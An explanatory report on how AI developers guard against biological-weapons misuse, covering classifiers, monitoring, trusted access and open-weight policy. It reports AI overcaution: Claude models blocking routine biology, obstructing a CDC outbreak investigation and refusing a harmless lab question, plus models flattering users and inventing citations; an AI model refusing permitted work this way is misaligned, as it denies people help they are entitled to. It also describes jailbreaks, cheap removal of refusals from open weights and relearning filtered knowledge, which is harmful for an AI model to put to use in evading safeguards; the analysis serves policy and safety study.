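The system checks all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI also looks for suspicious accounts, using software and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats. It tries to keep banned users from returning under another name.

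By July 2026 OpenAI had added more safeguards. Sol and a cheaper version of GPT-5.6 have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other software checks several conversations together for patterns that no single message would reveal. OpenAI reasons that an attacker must complete several steps to cause severe harm, so a safeguard can still prevent it after one step succeeds. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

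Extra layers of monitoring take time and computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised AI chip, observes that nearly every saving in the design of such monitors brings a loss elsewhere. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning monitor in the background so that users don't have to wait. This means it may ban a user only after they have read a harmful answer.

Outside tests suggest that OpenAI is more reluctant to refuse than some developers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. Sol answered 99% of the harmless questions, so it rarely inconvenienced ordinary users, but it refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of those, which SecureBio attributes to trained refusals combined with surrounding safeguards. Some of the high-risk answers Sol gave would matter little on their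 own, but a novice who asked dozens of such questions could learn a good deal.

The companies also use outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models without some of their protections, and access to its monitors' reasoning. Such access helps testers find weaknesses much faster than a member of the public could. This is useful for fixing the weaknesses, but it makes the testers' success a poor estimate of a novice's chances of getting past the safeguards.

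### Designed for someone who needs months of help

Both companies' designs assume a person who can't do the work alone. Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions for a model to turn a non-expert into a serious danger. Its answers must be reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. It must help with the great majority of the person's questions, and its help must be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, unlike a trick that works on only one question.

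This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, though it accepts that its defenses against them will occasionally fail. When it released Opus 4, it expected people to discover new jailbreaks, but thought effective universal ones would be public on no more than 10 to 20% of days.

Over a six-month project, that gap would leave a working jailbreak public for 18 to 36 days, and a person can ask dozens of questions in one day. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the novice needing help repeatedly, as new problems arise in the laboratory, and on the company blocking each jailbreak before the next problem comes up.

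The Cambridge trial offers some support for this, since only about one in twenty participants completed the core tasks after eight weeks with the models. One good session with a 2025 model would therefore probably not be enough, though a better model might give a more complete plan at the start.

Jailbreaks also tend to make answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74% right normally but only 49% and 32% under two kinds of attack. The extra mistakes would hurt novices most, because novices rarely notice such mistakes. But the size of the loss varied a lot, so attackers may find methods that harm the answers less.

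OpenAI likewise expects that someone would have to keep questioning its model for weeks or months to cause harm. NTI argues that this makes it feasible to detect such people and intervene, since each request is another chance to notice them. OpenAI also prepared for experts who want to make known agents, a group its thresholds, as worded, don't cover. An expert may need far fewer answers, which gives OpenAI fewer chances to detect them.

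The expectation that a novice would need to ask questions for months comes from consulting specialists and mapping the steps of an attack. It is plausible, but no experiment has measured how many answers a novice would need. The companies based their choice of what to defend largely on this expectation.

### What happened after May 2025

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its classifiers since it launched the upgraded version in May 2025, which was much better than it had expected. This is the most important evidence about novices, because they are more likely to copy a jailbreak than to invent one.

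Private jailbreaks are harder to count. Anthropic pays contractors to watch criminal forums and markets, and they had found none for sale, though the company acknowledges that the contractors may not have gotten into the right ones. Its bounty program had more than 100 active participants a month and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants found some, as did outside testers, and by February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

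The repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In 2025 it had shown that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, though deploying it might take days. In that experiment, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic had also warned that deeper weaknesses might take weeks or months to fix. Slow repairs matter little while a jailbreak stays private but would matter a great deal if someone published it.

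Anthropic had also cut back on the slower, more powerful checks it had planned to run after conversations ended, because they seldom produced anything it could act on. In June 2026, however, it began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. That should help against a persistent novice, whose individual questions may look innocent.

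OpenAI's record looks less reassuring. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that some had received detailed instructions. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and American law did not require it to.

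The report shows that dangerous answers reached users despite several layers of protection, but not how many of those users intended harm or whether the instructions would have worked. The hundreds of accounts involved are also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI evidently found them. But it found them after the users had received the answers, so the protection depended on the users not yet having had time to use what they had learned.

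### Fable 5 and the cost to ordinary users

For about a year, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons, and most biologists could use Claude normally. That changed in June 2026 with the release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it was no longer sure the narrow range was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Neither reason mainly concerns novices, so the company was starting to move beyond the threat model its classifiers were built for.

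Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology blocked. When its classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. This is less annoying than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic reported that its safeguards, which also covered hacking and attempts to copy the model, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But that average is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, who would run into the biology block constantly, because it includes people who only write software and might never run into it.

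The company knew it was blocking too much. It could have held the model back until it had better classifiers, but estimated that this would delay everyone by weeks or months. It released Fable 5 with the broad block instead, so programmers and office workers could use it immediately while biologists, doctors and students had to wait.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a partial remedy on 7 August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then trained a new classifier on examples written to match. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors could use it more for clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged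 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, but the company planned to give vetted researchers fuller access.

The size of the reduction shows how broad the original block was. If Anthropic's tests resembled normal use, the company decided two months later that Fable 5 could safely answer roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests it had previously handed over. Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

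The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that harmless requests had sometimes stopped users' sessions mid-task, and that the blocking had become a running joke. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship with Claude earlier in 2026 because the model refused some of its questions. Investigating an outbreak requires asking about dangerous pathogens, so a safeguard against biological attacks can obstruct the people who would respond to one.

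Models also differ widely in what they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models responded to the sequences of toxins and of harmless biological molecules. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had left under lighter safeguards, refused none of either. The gap between Sonnet and Opus suggests that much of the inconvenience to biologists comes from imprecise safeguards, and that developers could reduce it without letting through many more dangerous requests.

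### One malicious user in a million

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people, because so few users want to build a biological weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million is malicious and that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users. Even if it catches every malicious user, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people for each one. If it catches only half of them, it will flag about 2,000 innocent people for each malicious user it catches.

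The number of innocent people who set off the classifier depends on how often they use the model, because Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of requests and one person may make hundreds. If each harmless request had an independent 0.05% chance of setting off the classifier, about 5% of people who made 100 such requests would set it off at least once.

A company can do much better by looking for repeated flags. On the same assumptions, only about 20 innocent people in a million would set off the classifier three or more times in 100 requests. A novice who needed dozens of dangerous answers would probably reach three flags quickly, unless they had a jailbreak that hid the requests from the classifier. Companies can therefore use the expectation that novices need months of help to detect them, as well as to decide which jailbreaks to worry about.

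False alarms fall more heavily on biologists than on other users. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new attacks in 2025, the share of graduate-level biology questions that it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. At that rate, a biologist who asked 100 such questions would be flagged about 20 times. A developer that counted flags to find suspicious users would therefore mostly find biologists, which is one reason to vet users as well.

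The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the users who are flagged. If a slightly weaker model simply answers them instead, a thousand mistakes for each malicious user may be reasonable to make a pandemic less likely. A ban is much more serious for someone who relies on the model for work, and a report to the police is more serious still. OpenAI contacts the police only in extreme cases, which spares most innocent people that outcome but also lets the company decide which threats the authorities hear about. A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in May 2026 would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats to the government. If the bill treated every classifier flag as evidence, investigators would receive the names of about a thousand innocent people for each malicious user.

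## Does keeping weights closed still matter?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce the model's safeguards. Since 2023 this has been the main argument against open weights. That argument is harder to act on in late 2026 because capable open models already exist, most of them from Chinese companies, and nobody can recall them.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can later withdraw the download, but can't delete the copies people already have or stop them from sharing more. The developer also can't see what someone asks a copy running on their own machine. Users can leave out the classifiers and remove the model's refusals by training it further.

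A novice doesn't need to know how to alter a model, because other people publish altered versions. When Meta released its open model Llama 2 in 2023, a version that no longer refused requests appeared within two days. Novices can also copy jailbreaks from more skilled people, but a developer can repair its classifier after a jailbreak is published, while it can do nothing about an altered copy of its model.

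Some oversight is sometimes still possible after a developer publishes a model's weights. The largest open models need specialised hardware, so most individuals have to use them through a hosting company. The host knows which models it runs, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor misuse. But the host has to agree, and some open models are small enough to run on a personal device.

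### The 2023 experiment

Early experimental support for the argument in biology came from MIT. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The team included Kevin Esvelt and Emily Soice, who had worked on the MIT classroom exercise earlier that year, so the two studies were not fully independent.

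Participants used two versions of Llama 2, Meta's original and one that other developers had altered so that it wouldn't refuse. They played a bioterrorist who openly declares his intentions, and spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, which makes a new pandemic unlikely. They wanted blatant requests because even the weakly safeguarded models of 2023 would refuse those, so the original Llama 2 could stand in for a future model that reliably refuses every dangerous request.

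The original model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more useful. Nobody obtained all the information they needed, though one person came very close. The researchers reported that the altered model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise its wrong answers. Later trials showed that novices are poor at this. Altering the model cost about $200, while the researchers estimated that training the original cost $3 million to $6 million.

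The study clearly shows that people can remove a model's refusals cheaply. It doesn't show how much either version of the model helped, because no group worked with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues criticise it for this and for not examining how well the safeguards on closed models work. The second omission matters because the study in effect compares an open model with an imaginary closed one whose safeguards never fail. The 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science* makes a broader complaint. It reviews the evidence on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and concludes that none of the paper's citations on the subject gave good evidence for a ban.

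Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already on the internet. They argued that chatbots make it quicker to understand and to turn into a plan, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is plausible, but without an internet-only group, their study could not measure how much quicker. Later trials that included such a group found large gains for novices on written tasks and little or no clear gain in the laboratory.

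Gopal and colleagues wanted the law to make developers liable for any catastrophe their published weights contribute to, whoever causes it, and to require them to carry insurance. The same rule would apply to a company that let someone steal its weights. They relied mainly on a forecast that later models would give much better help, since they accepted that 2023's models were arguably not yet dangerous enough to keep closed.

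### The case for openness

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. In their six-step test, an analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and then the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could respond, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

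Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of different dangers, including the one by Gopal and colleagues, and found six of them incomplete. The test can also count against openness. They concluded that open models had added considerably to the risk from fake sexual images of real people and had already caused harm, but they found too little evidence to tell whether the same was true of bioweapons. Some of them had an interest in the outcome because they worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but they were right about the gap in the evidence.

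Open weights also have benefits that a ban would remove. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to an AI company. Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Users don't have to accept one company's view of which questions are acceptable, which matters to biologists whose harmless questions Claude won't answer.

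The US government reached a similar conclusion. In July 2024 the NTIA (2024), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models for danger but not to restrict them. It wanted to preserve the option of restricting some kinds of model later. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* also considered restricting powerful open models and simply accepting or promoting openness.

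That was a reasonable decision in mid-2024, when the published trials had found no significant benefit to would-be attackers. However, if evidence of danger arrives a year after a model's release, the government can restrict only models that are still unpublished.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers can make an irreversible release safer by finding out beforehand what an attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI trained a private copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and tested that copy. Developers had usually measured how often an open model refused dangerous requests, but that measurement reveals little about a model that other people can alter.

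OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who still could not build such a model from scratch. A lone novice does not fit this description but could use whatever such an attacker published. OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the model to comply with dangerous requests, gave it additional training in biology and let it search the web. The altered copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. On one set of long written questions, it scored higher than human experts, while the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer.

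On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered copy scored one point higher than the closed model o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level for biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, and their results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

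OpenAI did not give the other open models the extra training it gave gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That somewhat strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss, since its real advantage over them was probably smaller than it appeared from the scores. But it also means that open models as a group were more capable than the comparison showed. A model rated below High could still know a lot of biology, since o3 had already beaten most virologists at troubleshooting. By August 2025, four months after o3 reached that level, anyone could download a model that knew about as much biology as o3.

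Another weakness of comparing a new open model with existing ones is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last and acceptable on its own, could add up to a large increase in danger. OpenAI's formal thresholds avoid this problem by using the tools of 2021 as the baseline. For gpt-oss, however, the company gave more weight to what was already available, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

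### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Another approach is to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss by roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. This made no detectable difference. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report much better results from more thorough filtering. They trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. A simple filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version a classifier then restored some of the harmless ones. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. Even with the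 classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge. On the harder of two biology tests, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards for open models had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless further training, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, did not weaken the protection either, though it quickly undid the main alternative the researchers tested.

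O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two AI chips, and a determined attacker could continue longer. They think finding suitable text would be harder, since the relatively harmless collection they used had cost its makers more than $200,000. That would be a serious obstacle for most novices, but a trained biologist, who knows the literature, would find it much easier.

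Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it could answer questions about the passage well. An additional safeguard made that harder, but no combination of safeguards worked when the model had been both trained further and given the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document gains less from a model. That is partly true, but a beginner may have the document and still need it explained.

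These results may not apply to leading models. The study's models had 6.9 billion weights and modest abilities, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions rather than laboratory problems. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from the other biology it has learned. A filtered model would also be less useful to virologists with good reasons to ask. The developer of a closed model could give vetted researchers the missing documents, but the publisher of an open model can't choose who receives them.

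### Policy in 2026

The American government has still not restricted open weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August that the resulting tests would be voluntary and would leave out open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the plan covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might add open ones after a breakthrough (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

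The exemption may not have lasted. Just over a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. It is unclear whether it did, because officials had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even if the tests include open models, they concern cybersecurity and would not show how much those models could help with a biological weapon.

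Closed models have faced tougher action. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could act within a day because one company controlled access, but it has no such power over a model that people have already downloaded.

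Congress has treated open models mainly as an issue of competition with China. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The NTIA had recommended monitoring open models two years earlier, so this is a poor result for that policy. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative and sharing more information about threats. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist over claims that they copied American models.

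The committee describes the release of open models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. This is a rival government's interpretation, but if it is even partly right, China has little reason to stop its companies from publishing weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, but not if it classes them as posing a systemic risk, so the exemption helps the developers of the most capable models least.

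### How far behind open models are

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models now come from China, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and recent versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. It cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that in July the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had put the general lag at six to twelve months.

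Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology. The most useful public comparison is still OpenAI's from 2025, which covered DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. No independent biology evaluation of the 2026 Kimi or DeepSeek models appears to be public. This is a serious gap, because someone refused by Claude or ChatGPT would probably try these models next. A useful evaluation would test altered versions as well as the originals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

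Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If open models were twelve months behind in biology, the longest of these estimates, they would have caught up with Opus 4 by May 2026. So even without such tests, we can infer that people can now probably download a model about as capable as the one Anthropic thought needed classifiers, and run it without any.

A small comparison from September suggests how good open models have become at ordinary biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how the researcher Bede Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, gave several models the same research question about a routine method for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four Chinese open models answered, and Quick graded their answers.

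The best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5, but both used their highest effort setting while Opus 5 used a lower one. At the setting with the same name as Opus 5's, the open models scored between 60% and 75%, so Opus 5 tied for first. DeepSeek's 85% answer cost $0.05 and the Opus 5 answer cost $2.15.

One question and one grader aren't enough to establish which model is better at biology. The question was also harmless, so the answers don't show whether the open models would have refused a dangerous one. The comparison does show that a strict closed model can drive legitimate researchers to an open one. This inconveniences them, and if malicious users switch too, the closed model's developer loses the chance to detect them.

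### Copying a model without stealing it

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect its abilities from being copied. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, which it can collect through an ordinary account. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models by methods like this. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude and introduced new technical defences in October.

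A copy made this way does not include the original's classifiers. It may learn some of the original's refusals if the collected answers include them, but the second developer decides whether to keep them. But classifiers also limit what can be copied. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5, a company copying that model could have learned little biology from it directly. The company could still have copied more general skills in reasoning and planning, and trained its model on published biology.

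The other danger is that someone simply steals the weights. The security controls Anthropic introduced in 2025 should stop almost any lone actor, but the company did not claim they would stop a government's intelligence service. It was also still planning better protection against sophisticated insiders.

### Who gains from open weights

Open weights help every kind of attacker, but some more than others. A novice can learn from an open model through months of work, and no company can monitor this or cut off access. The Cambridge trial gives some reassurance about open models that match the closed models of mid-2025, but the open models of late 2026 are more capable.

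Closed weights still provide a delay. If the lag in biology is like the one in cybersecurity, each advance stays behind a company's safeguards for four to seven months before an open model matches it. Many laboratory projects take longer than that, so a patient attacker could wait. The delay helps mainly if governments and companies use it to test what the new ability adds, tighten the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines.

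Closed models also continue to attract capable attackers, even though open ones are available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, mostly for hacking. These attackers evidently thought a closed model was worth the risk of detection. Anthropic found and stopped them because it could see their activity, which it could not have done if they had used a private copy of an open model.

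A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, so a slightly weaker open model may be good enough, and using it leaves no record with an AI company. A government gains the same privacy from an open model, though it may also be able to build or steal its own. Closed weights are therefore most useful against people who need the best available help and can't get it elsewhere. In late 2026 that still includes many novices, but the group shrinks whenever a better open model appears.

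## Trained experts and insiders

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Olvera counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had carried out the attack alone. Ivins had worked for two decades as a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

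The FBI's scientific evidence included a genetic link between the spores in the letters and those in a flask that Ivins looked after. At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed this work and found in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge the rest of the case, which included records showing that Ivins had worked unusually late in the laboratory before the letters were sent.

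Ivins's guilt is therefore the FBI's conclusion, not an established fact. But unlike a novice, he was an expert on anthrax, his employer supplied the material, and he had permission to be in the laboratory at night. A chatbot that refused to teach beginners would not have hindered him.

### What AI could add for trained people

A scientist who wants to misuse an agent they already work with probably gains little from a chatbot. AI could matter more to a scientist who lacks one part of the necessary knowledge. In 2023, Casagrande told the Senate forum that chatbots could help an experienced scientist with the parts of an attack that no scientific education covers.

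Matt Sharkey estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 Americans could misuse a virus's genome. According to Olvera, he started with roughly 100,000 biology faculty and doctoral students and estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them have both the basic skills and the equipment. He thought only about a third of those would work out a key method from published papers by themselves. If an AI model explained the method to the rest, the number of capable people in universities would roughly triple. That is a much smaller increase than the elevenfold one Righetti assumed for science graduates, but everyone in Sharkey's group already has a laboratory.

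AI could also help an insider by saving time, since a shorter secret project is easier to hide. Sharkey and Michael Montague, whose estimate was far lower, disagreed partly about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. If a model cut months of reading and failed experiments to weeks, colleagues would have fewer chances to notice.

With an AI model's help, an expert might also attempt a more harmful weapon than they could have designed alone. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, which limited the harm the 2001 letters could do. The AI companies worry most that their models could help someone design a new contagious agent, and they try to measure this when they test the models with experts.

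### Tests with PhD-level scientists

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* summarises three exercises in which experts worked with Claude Opus 4.6. In a trial that Deloitte designed, PhD-level participants wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task. The protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, or errors that would make the work fail. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would let it rule out the higher level of danger, and the result was well above that threshold.

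The average of 5.6 is reassuring about the protocols participants could write in the time they had. It is weaker evidence about a real project, in which a skilled scientist would run the experiment, see it fail and correct the protocol. An average can also be low even if one plan was unusually good. And 5.6 doesn't measure uplift, because it describes the quality of the protocols, not how much Claude changed it.

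In another trial, PhD-level participants wrote detailed reports on new biological workflows. Some reports worried some of the experts who read them, but none worried all of them. This result is less reassuring than the first because it doesn't show which experts were right.

Anthropic also asked specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity to spend two days trying to get dangerous ideas and designs out of the model. They generally agreed that it made research faster and broader. It was very good at summarising papers and producing many ideas, but did not consistently produce any that weren't already in the scientific literature. It also flattered users, invented citations, and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. These weaknesses probably hinder experts less than beginners.

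Results from tests without human participants were more worrying. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on questions about engineering harmless biological agents in creative ways, compared with 14% for people with doctorates. It also passed the lower of two thresholds on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three. Anthropic treats the 60% score as weak evidence because nobody knows what score would indicate real danger.

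Anthropic had also removed some material from the training data to make the model less dangerous, which somewhat lowered its scores. The company acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly reverse this with further training.

Later models seem to be more useful to experts. *CB Threat Models*, a section of Anthropic's online summary of its testing, describes Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, as able to give specific information that saves even experts substantial time. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In February, it had judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give such actors this much help in producing new weapons.

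### The threat model for expert teams

Anthropic has a separate threat model for skilled attackers, in which "moderately resourced" groups, such as teams backed by experts, make and use a new chemical or biological weapon capable of far more damage than Covid-19. It compares AI's role to that of a team of world-class specialists who suggest hypotheses, design experiments and help revise them. Anthropic is mainly considering secret weapons programs here, but says it will consider individuals and smaller groups if models become good enough for them to attempt such work.

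For a catastrophe of this kind to happen, a well-funded group would have to try to design such a weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. The company finds each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still gives the threat priority because the damage could be so great and there might be little warning. It also admits that it has not worked out in detail which kinds of help from a model would matter most, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure.

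The anthrax letters fit neither this threat model nor the one for novices. Ivins, if he was the sender, was an expert who worked alone with a known agent and killed five people. Classifiers screen questions regardless of who asks them, so those built to stop novices would still block many of the questions such an expert might ask Claude. But Anthropic said in August that sophisticated actors know how to make "dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits".

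In February 2026, Anthropic's classifiers targeted only the novice threat and did not cover everything an expert team might ask. Anthropic said that blocking all of those uses could seriously slow medical research, and that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the downsides for society.

When Anthropic did extend the safeguards, with Claude Fable 5 in June, they hindered research much as it had feared. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Anthropic's models could do work typical of the early stages of drug development, but acknowledges that its most capable model blocked life-science research tasks. The company wrote that opening that model to scientists was one of its highest priorities. In effect, it now had to decide which people to trust with the answers instead of which questions were safe to answer.

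The broad block also protects less than it seems to, because when Fable declines a biology question, Claude Opus 5 usually answers instead. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons and gives it the narrower protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. A scientist whom Fable turns away therefore loses only the help that Fable could give beyond what Opus 5 can, unless the question is dangerous enough for Opus 5 to refuse as well.

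### Judging the newest models

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had updated its threshold for new weapons since the February report, so judgements made before and after the update may not be strictly comparable.

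By these standards, every recent large Claude model is at the lower level, CB-1, and none has reached the upper level, CB-2. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats it as having CB-1 capabilities. In the same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic was least sure about Mythos 5, calling its decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

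Mythos 5 falls below CB-2 even though it could significantly help a well-resourced group, because CB-2 concerns replacing an expert. A model can greatly help a team that already has experts long before it can replace them. The threshold therefore comes too late to be a useful warning about insiders, who are experts themselves. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it blocked most biology on Fable 5 without waiting for a model to reach CB-2.

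The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper threshold, but he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in ability before it arrived. His doubt is reasonable because models already outscore people on most of the automated tests, so a higher score adds little information, and the verdict depends on trials with small numbers of experts and on how other experts read the results. The group MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, also pointed out this dependence on human-run tests. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, three models earlier in the release series that includes Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

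Expert trials are slow and expensive, and a company can't run one for every intermediate version of a model. A trial every few months will show a gradual rise in ability, but the company won't find out about a sudden jump until the next trial, by which time its own staff may have been using the model for weeks. A late warning would matter less for Fable, which already blocks dual-use biology, than for Mythos. Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and its users include the people best able to exploit a jump in ability.

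### Who gets a model with fewer restrictions

AI companies offer trusted access programs for scientists who have a good reason to ask dangerous questions. A company checks the applicant and then relaxes its safeguards for them. Companies differ in whom they check and how much they relax the safeguards.

In February Anthropic said that a major life-sciences company, which it did not name, could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block answers in real time. A few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic checked applicants by hand and required them to show a legitimate business need.

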